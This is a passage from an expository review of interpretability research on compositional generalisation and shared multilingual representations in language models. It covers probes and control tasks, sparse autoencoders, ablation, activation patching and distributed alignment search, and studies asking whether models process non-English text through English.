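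Moving some objects to the front of their sentences raised the transformer's score on modified subjects from 0% to 18.6%. Adding training sentences such as *A leaf painting the spaceship froze* raised it to 82.7%, provided that the formulas used the same symbol for both kinds of modifier. But these sentences also contained subjects with modifiers, which the original training data lacked, so they did more than correct the format. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who has seen modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that subjects can't have them.

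The format had also made some things too easy, because its variable numbers followed the order of the words. The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, uses random numbers and accepts any consistent renumbering. Scores fell when the numbers were randomized. On modified subjects, the transformer averaged 4.5% and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time, averaged 13.4%.

An earlier simplification of COGS removed the variables altogether, and models scored much higher on it. But its formula for *A zebra needs to walk* means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, and the two could be different zebras. Models no longer had to keep track of which zebra was which, so their scores rose partly because the formulas left out some of the sentences' meaning.

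### From behaviour to representation

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds need systematic representations, but benchmarks such as COGS measure systematic behaviour. Vegner and colleagues warn against treating evidence about behaviour as evidence about representations.

A network or an animal can succeed at a task without having the representation the task is meant to test. Psychologists used to give animals a pair of shapes, such as two red ones, and reward them for choosing a pair with the same relation, such as two blue ones. They took success as a sign that the animals had a concept of sameness. Later experiments found that some animals were responding only to how varied the items in a set were. A network can also fail despite having the right representations, because later layers may be unable to use them. Vegner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kobayashi and others trained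 a transformer on a task that involved recombining a few hidden variables. The experimenters could recover the variables from the transformer's activations, but it still failed on combinations outside its training range.

A model would be a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument if it passed a well-designed test of strong systematicity without having systematic representations. But researchers could not tell from its answers alone whether it had such representations.

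Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. They point out that language models aren't literally like this, since they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more serious worry is that models do well mainly on tasks that resemble their training examples. Better behavioural experiments and methods that examine what happens inside the model can help to settle this.

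### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To build one for grammatical subjects, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves each word's vector from one layer and labels each word as a subject or not. For each label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and it chooses the label with the highest sum. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the vectors contain information about subjects in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

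A structural probe tests whether a model's word vectors encode the grammatical tree of a whole sentence. Given the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words, it learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) is close to the number of steps between the words in the tree. In *The cake on the table burned*, *table* is next to *burned* but two steps away in the tree, because *table* belongs to *cake*, while *cake* is four words from *burned* but only one step away. The probe succeeds if distances after multiplying by B follow the tree rather than the word order.

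A probe may also learn the task on its own, without using grammatical information in the vectors. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from a set of 45, the number of parts of speech in their data. Each word kept its label wherever it occurred. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real part-of-speech labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

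They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2% accuracy, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network was about as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but much more selective on the second. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from vectors that make it easier to tell which word is which.

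A probe's accuracy on random labels depends on how clearly the vectors identify each word, as well as on the probe's own capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had indicated the opposite.

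A control is more informative if it targets a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls. For a probe that detects grammatical subjects, the likely shortcut is the noun itself, since *spy* is probably a subject more often than *table*. A fair test would use the same nouns equally often in both roles.

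A researcher can fit a probe for a property on English and then apply it to French. If the probe works on French, the two languages encode the property in similar directions. But the model may not use the property in either language. Ravichander and colleagues, whom Vegner and colleagues cite, found that probes can recover a property even when it is random noise in the training data and useless for the task.

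### Learning a dictionary of features

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. Given an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature values f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + c)

x̂ = Df + e.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, c, D and e to reduce the error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values. The penalty keeps most features at zero, so the autoencoder reconstructs each vector from only a few. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example, as "smallness".

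A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to one of the model's perceptron layers and predicts that layer's output, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later perceptron layers. Lindsey and colleagues used one to trace how features for "small" and "opposite" lead to "large".

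These methods suggest which parts a model might be using, but two faults make them unreliable as evidence on their own. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, cite both as reasons for preferring another method. The first is that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in untrained models. A network with random weights still gives different vectors to different words, and an autoencoder can pick up those differences, so a feature for "small" needn't be something the model has learned. Researchers can control for this by training the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model and comparing the results to see what training adds.

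The other fault is that the features vary between training runs of the autoencoder. One run might find a single feature for smallness in both English and French, while another might find a separate feature for each language. The number of shared features would then depend partly on the autoencoder. Repeating the training helps show which features are stable, and changing a feature's value while the model runs helps show whether that feature affects the output.

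### Removing a direction

The simplest such change is ablation, which removes a feature's contribution. If u is a direction of length 1, h an activation vector and μ the average vector at that layer, then

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · u) u.

The product (h − μ) · u measures how far h lies from the average along u. Subtracting that amount of u from h leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. If the model's output then changes in the expected way, the model was probably using information along u.

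*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) applied this formula to directions that separate English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small language model. Given Chinese prompts, the model wrote 89.0% of its characters in Chinese. Ablating the direction in early or middle layers left this share unchanged, but ablating it in the last layer reduced it to 17.6%, and the model mostly switched to English. The formula moves the vector to the average of the calibration texts along u, which isn't neutral in any absolute sense, and the model may treat that average as English.

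A large change could also damage the model in some general way, so Srivastav compared changes along the language direction with random ones of the same size. With English prompts, adding a large vector along the language direction in layer 18 made 99.4% of the output Chinese, while random vectors of the same length made only 2.7% of it Chinese. If ablating a direction has no effect, that is evidence that the model doesn't need the direction, but not proof that it never uses it, because a language model can sometimes compensate for the loss of a component.

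### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model computed for another text. Suppose the base prompt is *The opposite of "small" is "* and the source prompt has *hot* in place of *small*. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the base prompt again, replacing the vector at *small* in one layer with the source vector at *hot*. If the answer changes from "large" to "cold", the copied vector contained enough information to change it. Repeating this at other layers and positions shows where the information is at each stage. To test whether languages share representations, the researcher can use a source prompt in French.

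Patching copies the whole vector, including whatever it contains about the language, the position and the neighbouring words as well as the concept. A successful patch therefore can't show which of these the model used. Patching may also create a mixture of old and new activations that no text would produce, and the model's response to such a mixture is a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only part of the vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning that it first chooses new axes for the activation space. In the simplest case it learns one direction a, of length 1. If b is the base vector and s the source vector, the new vector is

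b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a.

For example, let the base b be (3, 1), the source s be (1, 5) and the direction a be (0.6, 0.8). The component along a is 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source, so the formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gives (4.2, 2.6). This new vector has the source's component along a, 4.6, and keeps the base's component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is −1.8.

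To find a, the researcher specifies what the model should output after each swap. For example, if the base is *The man near the cabinet* and the source is *The men near the cabinet*, the patched model should continue with *are*. Training adjusts a so that the swaps produce the specified outputs as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The same method works with several perpendicular directions, which together form a subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method so that training also determines the subspace's number of dimensions.

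### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS is based on causal abstraction. A researcher writes a simple algorithm for a task, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

The schoolbook algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, for example, adds the ones digits, notes whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens digits and any carried one. It carries a one in 27 + 64, which gives 91, but not in 18 + 11. If the algorithm runs on 27 + 64 but takes its carry variable from 18 + 11, it gives 81. If a subspace of a language model represents the carry, copying that subspace from a run on 18 + 11 to a run on 27 + 64 should make the model answer 81 too. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the model gives the same answer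 as the algorithm.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that different algorithms can fit the same network equally well, so even a perfect score does not rule out other algorithms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even when a network agrees with an algorithm under every corresponding intervention, it can be unclear where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires assigning each one its own part of the network, with no overlaps.

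The representation of a matched variable may also break down into representations of its parts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect matches for two relations, equality and entailment between words. The representation of entailment broke down into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality did not break down into representations of the two items compared. So a researcher who finds a subspace for "John loves Mary" still has to test whether it contains a representation of John.

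### Maps that fit too much

DAS normally uses rotations, which only turn the axes of the activation space. Some features may have a more complicated shape that a more flexible map could find. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under fairly mild assumptions, including that the network never gives two different inputs the same activations.

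They also showed this with Pythia language models. Given *Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to*, a competent model continues with *Juana*. The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the names come in the same order in both sentences. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when they had random weights and couldn't do the task. An untrained network's activations still differ from one sentence to another, so the map can compute the order of the names itself and then change the activations so that the network outputs the right name. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the models were fully trained.

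The perfect scores came from held-out sentences of the same kind, so an ordinary train–test split didn't reveal the problem. Sutter and colleagues note that their proof doesn't guarantee that such a map will generalise to unseen inputs. A test with harder new examples might still expose the problem.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't entirely remove this danger. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a rule by which *man* takes *is* and *woman* takes *are*. No competent model of English follows this rule, but an intervention can make a model appear to follow it. Suppose an activation has two values. The first is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second is negative for a singular subject and positive for a plural one, and it determines the verb. Then *the man* is (−3, −1) and *the woman* is (3, −1). Applying the DAS formula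 along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with the man as base and the woman as source, gives about (0, 2). The second value is now positive, so the model prefers *are*. The intervention has turned a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number, although the model never connects the two.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for the man–woman rule in Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Ordinary rotations had weaker effects, but the authors also prove that rotations can find parasite features under stricter conditions. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B was a more troubling case, because researchers had seriously proposed that models use one. Rotations had failed to find it, but the more flexible map found a two-dimensional subspace that could control the tens digit. Removing this subspace lowered the model's accuracy at addition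 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model doesn't normally use that subspace to carry, though the result isn't conclusive because the model may have compensated for the loss.

In an earlier dispute over a related case, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a patch can create an illusion by linking a direction that has no effect on later layers to another that is normally inactive. Defenders of the method replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that have no effect on later layers, so using them isn't a fault in itself. The man–woman case doesn't depend on such directions. The model may use both gender and number as features without combining them in the way the intervention implies.

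Several checks help distinguish genuine from parasitic cases. Sutter and colleagues found that the direction separating singular from plural subjects was closely aligned with the direction that changed the verb in genuine number agreement, but perpendicular to it in the parasitic cases. Boguraev and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by pairing sentence openings such as *The man/men beside the car* with the unrelated words *dog* and *run*. A subspace for grammatical number should not be able to switch between these words. They also tested each subspace on unrelated constructions, where it should also have no effect.

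### Testing composition in a second language

Researchers testing composition with these methods have to choose which combinations to hold out. Suppose a model reads *John loves Mary* and then answers who loves Mary. DAS could learn a subspace for the agent from English sentences. Swapping this subspace from *Anna loves Paul* into *John loves Mary* should make the model answer that Anna loves Mary. When asked who is loved, the model should still answer Mary, since the swap was meant to leave the patient unchanged.

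Researchers can use Hadley's levels to choose the held-out sentences. To test weak systematicity, they could train DAS on Anna and Mary in both roles but leave out sentences that pair the two. To test strong systematicity, they could train DAS without Zoe as an agent, then swap her into that role. A model with one unit for each whole sentence should fail on the held-out sentences, because the training swaps would have involved other units.

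The researcher then applies the English subspace, without further training, to held-out combinations in French. If the swap works, the model reads *Jean aime Marie* and answers in French as if Anna or Zoe loved Marie. This test would detect a model that uses the same vectors for people in both languages but exchanges the vectors for agent and patient between them. In such a model, a swap in the English agent subspace would replace Marie instead of Jean. Probes fitted to each language separately would miss the difference. To guard against a parasite feature, the researcher should also check that removing the subspace impairs the model's answers about agents more than removing a random subspace does.

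Sentences that DAS hasn't trained on may still have been in the model's own training data. To avoid this, researchers studying a pretrained model could use invented names, which also have the advantage of being the same in English and French. If they train a model for the experiment, they could instead leave chosen combinations out of its training data in both languages.

Boguraev and colleagues carried out part of this test by training interventions in one language and applying them to others, using fifteen languages and four models. But each intervention concerned a single grammatical contrast, such as singular against plural, and the test sentences did not put people into roles they had never filled. They also point out that a failure to transfer can be hard to interpret. English has singular and plural, while Arabic also has a dual form for two things. If an intervention on number worked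 in English but not in Arabic, the dual could be responsible, and DAS would not reveal this.

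## Do models use the same features for different languages?

The most direct test for shared features is to give a model the same text in two languages and compare the features that become active. Lindsey and colleagues did this with paragraphs on a wide range of topics and Claude's translations of them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, layer and pair of languages, they counted the features that were active somewhere in both versions and divided by the number active in at least one, a ratio called the intersection over union. Suppose an English paragraph activates 60 features, its French translation activates 50, and 40 are shared. Together the two versions activate 70 different features, so the ratio is 40/70, or 0.57.

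Unrelated texts also share features, since almost every paragraph contains commas and full stops. Lindsey and colleagues therefore calculated the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in each pair of languages. Any overlap above this baseline must come from something a text shares with its translation, which is mostly meaning, though names and numbers that look the same in both languages could contribute.

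In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features active on translations of the same text overlapped most in the middle layers. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, probably because the first layers assemble words from tokens and the last layers turn meanings back into tokens. A smaller model showed less overlap, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did. With only two models, it is hard to be sure that size caused the difference.

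The same article says this sharing suggests a universal "language of thought". But the ratio depends only on which features are active, so it can't show how the model combines them. If a model had one feature per word, *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John* would have a ratio of 1.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, reported a preliminary finding that the overlap between the features active on a text and on its translation rises with the text's length. The model might build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads, but a longer text also gives features more chances to become active by accident or for reasons unrelated to meaning. To distinguish these explanations, they compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with the first sentences of the French versions, and did the same for the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long on average,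 so accidental activity should affect both equally. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first when the paragraphs were translations of each other, but less when the paragraphs were unrelated. So the active features seem to become more specific to the content and less specific to the language as a text goes on. Some of the extra overlap may come from features for the paragraph's topic, which the model could share across languages without representing the last sentence's structure in the same way.

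### Training with little or no English

Many language models learn mostly from English text, so the shared features might be English features that the models reuse for other languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the training text, and the other languages shared the rest equally, which left each with only 2.5% when English was at 90%. Four of the models had 12 layers and learned from web text, while another four had 4 layers and learned from translated short stories.

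They then trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages. If pₗ is the proportion of a feature's active text samples that are in language l, the feature's entropy is

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ,

which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

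In the 12-layer models, average entropy was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, regardless of how much English was in the training data. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English, showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't depend on English or on having a dominant language. Harrasse and colleagues call shared features a property of the architecture, but the 4-layer models had similar entropy in every layer. The researchers attribute this to model size, although the 4-layer models were also trained on simpler text.

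English still had some influence. As its share of the training data grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped even more with each other, at 89%. If their features came from English, one would expect each to overlap most with English.

High entropy shows that a feature is active in many languages, but not that it is active for the same content in each. A feature for commas would score highly, and some of the most consistently shared features in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced the features behind individual predictions, such as the word after *Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four*. The middle layers again used groups of features that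 were active in several languages. Predictions of determiners, such as *the*, relied mostly on language-specific features.

### Why estimates of sharing differ

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* examines a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. The independent researcher Farseen Shaikh and two teammates trained sparse autoencoders on layer 28 of 36, then ran them on about 1,000 sentences in each of 61 languages. Of the 16,384 features, about 76% were active across many languages and scripts, 6% mainly in one script and 1.4% mainly in one language. The rest were mixed. One of the widely shared features responds to ordinal numbers, such as *third*, in six scripts.

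The number of language-specific features depended heavily on how the team counted them. They first counted 941, and 752 of those were Irish because an average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. When the team gave every language equal weight, only 226 language-specific features remained, and 93 of those were Irish. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none. The 76% figure is also approximate, because the autoencoders let through more weak features in use than they did in training.

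Such differences between languages would also affect the intersection over union. Even if all 90 features active on a Gujarati token were among the 645 active on an Irish one, the ratio would be only 90/645, or 0.14. A low ratio can therefore occur because one language activates many extra features, rather than because the model represents the same content differently in the two languages.

Sharing looks much rarer among features selected for a particular kind of content. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) ranked features by how strongly they were associated with slang in English, Hebrew and Russian, and took the top 100 for each language. Only 9 features were on all three lists in one layer and 10 in another, while more than 200 were on just one list. Even this small overlap was more than chance would explain. When the researchers shuffled the labels for slang and literal language 10,000 times,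 an average of 0.74 features appeared on all three lists, with a maximum of 7. Slang may be unusually language-specific, but the test was also stricter than the Tiny Aya count. Each feature had to be among the best indicators of slang in all three languages, whereas the Tiny Aya count required only that a feature be active in many languages.

Features can also depend on the script a language is written in. *Inside Tiny Aya* found about four times as many features tied to one script as to one language, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. When two languages use the same script, some of the features they share may come from spelling, so features shared by English and Chinese are better evidence of shared meaning than features shared by English and French.

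### Switching neurons off

None of these counts shows that a model needs what its languages share. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by disabling neurons, defined as single rows or columns of a weight matrix, in 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A neuron is related to a language if setting its weights to zero noticeably changes the model's output for every sample sentence in that language. Shared neurons are related to all six languages studied (English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili), and a language's "exclusive" neurons are the rest of its related neurons. The shared neurons made up roughly 0.3% of a model, as did the exclusive neurons of any one language.

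Disabling either the shared or the exclusive neurons made the models much worse at predicting text, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. In older models, such as the first Llama and Qwen 1.5, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In Qwen 2.5, disabling the shared neurons did far more damage than disabling the exclusive ones, often several orders of magnitude more. Within each series, models that did better on multilingual tests had more shared neurons relative to exclusive ones, with an average correlation of 0.92.

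Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought. But a neuron could be essential in every language without representing anything abstract, for example if it keeps activations in later layers within a workable range. Their categories are also rough, because a neuron related to five of the six languages counts as exclusive.

They trained one group of neurons at a time on ordinary text and found some evidence that the shared and exclusive groups have different functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose shared neurons were already especially important, training only the exclusive neurons raised scores on translated maths problems by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while training random neurons lowered scores by 0.6 points. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons raised scores the most, by 5.7 points. This would make sense if the larger model's shared neurons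 had little left to learn, but it doesn't show what they had learned.

### How neurons become shared during training

Nothing in the usual training objective explicitly requires a model to represent *house* and *casa* in the same way. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied how shared representations develop in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public copies from different stages of training. They trained probes to identify the language of a text from the model's activations. After 1,000 training steps, the probes did well at every layer of the 560-million-parameter model. After 400,000 steps, accuracy had dropped to 57% in the first layer and was lower in the middle layers than in the last ones. The probes still did well in the last layers, where the model needs information about the language to produce the right words.

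They then looked for neurons that indicated particular concepts, such as "earthquake". For each of 200 concepts, they collected English sentences with and without it and translated them by machine. They scored each neuron by how well its activity predicted whether the concept was present, and took the top 500 neurons in each language. By the end of training, two languages shared about 83 of these 500 neurons on average. Most of the overlap was in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Languages with the same script tended to be more alike, but so were Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have different scripts, so shared word fragments can't explain their similarity.

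Riemenschneider and Frank held the 500 neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish sentences at their typical values for that concept, and gave the model only the marker for the start of a text. After 10,000 training steps, the model usually wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. Early in training, the neurons must have carried information about Spanish as well as the concept, because the input contained nothing else that indicated Spanish. By the end of training, the concept neurons no longer determined the language, and the model defaulted to English.

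In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) observed a similar development with a different method. They trained crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several stages of training together, because the lists from separate autoencoders for each stage would be hard to compare. In models from three families, including a one-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, features tied to particular tokens or languages gradually gave way to more general ones.

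Riemenschneider and Frank think this happens because a model doesn't have space to store every concept separately in every language, so it learns to store each one once. Their results fit this explanation, but the comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model doesn't fit it easily. A larger model has more room for separate copies, yet Haiku shared more. Perhaps a larger model has enough capacity to learn what English and Chinese have in common, while a smaller one relies more on the surface form of the text. Testing this would require models of different sizes trained on the same data.

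### Do models think in English?

The English text from Spanish neurons is one of many signs that English has a special status. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this status in Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English. They used the logit lens, which converts the vectors of earlier layers into next-token probabilities as if each of those layers were the last.

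In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate *fleur* ("flower") into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word 花 nor the English *flower* had a noticeable probability. The probability of *flower* then rose sharply, although the task included no English, and fell again, and 花 overtook it towards the last layers. The same happened when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When it only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

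These results could appear even if the model does not translate through English, because the logit lens can describe a vector only in terms of the model's tokens. Suppose the first number in a vector measures how strongly the model represents the concept of a flower, and the second how strongly it is set to write Chinese. The logit lens gives *flower* a score equal to the first number, and 花 a score of 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second. A middle-layer vector of (3, 0) represents the concept and no particular language, but *flower* scores 3 and 花 only 2.4. If later layers change the vector to (3, 3), *flower* still scores 3 and 花 scores 4.2. The logit lens would show English turning into Chinese, although the model never represented the English word itself.

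Wendler and colleagues favoured the explanation that the model's middle layers use a space of concepts closer to English than to other languages, and that the model doesn't first translate into English and work from there.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) made a stronger case for English. They tested four models on whole sentences, instead of single words, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. For Mandarin, the proportion of words that passed through English in this way was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which had learned from the widest range of languages. Mandarin is a particularly clear case because its words don't look like English ones,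 whereas the Dutch word *water* is spelled the same in English.

Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did. These models therefore seem to use an English vocabulary internally rather than a language of thought with English grammar. If they composed English sentences and then translated them, words such as *the* and *and* would pass through English as well as *water* and *lake*.

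Schut and colleagues also tried to steer what the models wrote about. They made a vector for a topic by subtracting the activations for one set of sentences from those for another, then added it to the model's activations as it wrote. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language, even when the output was French or Mandarin. They argue that if the space were truly universal, vectors from all languages would have worked about equally well.

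English vectors may instead have an advantage because the model has read far more English and extracts the topic of an English sentence more reliably, which would make the English vector a cleaner measurement of a shared concept. One could test this by removing the part of the vector that identifies the language and seeing whether the advantage remains. Schut and colleagues found that topic vectors from different languages were fairly similar, but each also had a language-specific component.

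Another of their experiments fits well with the idea that languages share concepts. They mixed a model's activations for *the capital of Canada is* with its activations for the same phrase in another language. If each activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, any mixture keeps all of the Ottawa part and changes only the balance of languages. The models' accuracy generally stayed between their accuracies for the two languages. The language of the answer changed with the mixture, with a bias towards English.

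Lindsey and colleagues take a third view, which could explain this bias. They think Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "genuinely multilingual features" but has English as its default output. In the antonym prompts, shared features for saying "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English words than on words in other languages. French and Chinese relied more on additional features that directed the output to the right language. An English quotation mark promoted the English word mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise have inhibited it. Harrasse and colleagues saw something similar in their own models, where dominant languages had fewer features that were active on most of their tokens, consistent with a default language needing fewer signals to select it.

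The logit lens can't distinguish an English-centred space from shared features with an English default, because English words would appear first in either case. The results on grammatical words are evidence against full translation through English, and the model trained without English shows that languages can share features without it. Neither result establishes whether a model trained mostly on English represents concepts in an English way. That depends on whether content and language can be separated inside the model.

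### Separating the answer from its language

Qian and Scherrer (2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*) separated language from content by patching activations between translation tasks. They chose texts that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Each prompt ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the vector at this colon from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a successful run on a different text. If both vectors had the same effect, the effect couldn't come from the text's content.

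In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, vectors from English-target runs began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. At those layers, using a vector from the same text made no measurable difference. Starting at layer 17, vectors from the same text produced better translations than control vectors from a different text.

A reading test with four possible answers per question gave the same result. Qian and Scherrer used questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the vector from the correct run into the incorrect run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying vectors from other questions left accuracy near 25%, the level expected from guessing.

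Switches to a language other than English mostly began at layers 22 to 24 and were less reliable. Patching switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, and at most 12% between Norwegian and Swedish. Two other models showed the same order of changes. In Qwen3.5-9B, patching began to switch the output to English at layer 18, change its content at layer 19, and switch between closely related languages at layer 28. In Llama 3.1 8B, these changes began at layers 13, 14 and 24, but were more gradual.

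These findings favour the view that English is the default output. If content and English were inseparable, a vector from an unrelated text shouldn't have switched the language as effectively as one from the same text. However, the vectors that produced English came from runs prompted for English and may have carried that instruction. The patching therefore doesn't show by itself that a run prompted for Chinese also goes through an English stage. The order also applies only to the last position in the prompt. The content must have been present earlier, at the words of the text.

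Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch the output to English with sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma, copying the full vector put 76–97% of outputs into English. Adding features for English and removing those for the original language left the share of English outputs at its usual 0–5%, even with up to 100 features or four times the strength. Poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain this, because the autoencoders reconstructed Gemma's vectors well. Other autoencoders might still find the missing features. But if part of the preference for English lies outside such features, studies that count shared features will underestimate that preference.

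## Does a feature shared by two languages do the same work in both?

A feature for addition could be active in both an English run and a Chinese run but have different effects in each, because later layers also take language-specific features as input and may respond differently to the same value. Similar vectors can also have different effects.

### Similar vectors, different functions

A common measure of similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of a table X be a model's vectors for some English sentences, and the rows of Y its vectors for their French translations. After subtracting each column's average,

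CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the sentences have the same pattern of similarities in both languages, up to an overall change of scale.

CKA depends most on the directions along which the vectors vary most. Suppose four English sentences, each translated into French, cover every combination of two topics and two agents. The first number in each English vector is 10 if the sentence is about cooking and −10 if it is about football, and the second is 1 if John is the agent and −1 if Mary is. If the French vectors have the same first number but a second number that matches the English one only half the time, CKA is still 0.9999. If the second number has the opposite sign in every French vector, which swaps John and Mary, CKA is exactly 1 because it ignores reflections as well as rotations.

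Similarity scores can also mislead in trained networks. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA still indicated high similarity between a network's original vectors and an altered version, although accuracy had dropped by over 15 percent. In another, moving a single example's vector reduced the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. Cosine similarity can be misleading too. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) reports high cosine similarity in the middle layers of English–Finnish models even for unrelated sentences, because all the models' vectors lie in a small region. Translations scored higher than unrelated sentences, but this was also true in an untrained model, perhaps because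 translations contain the same names.

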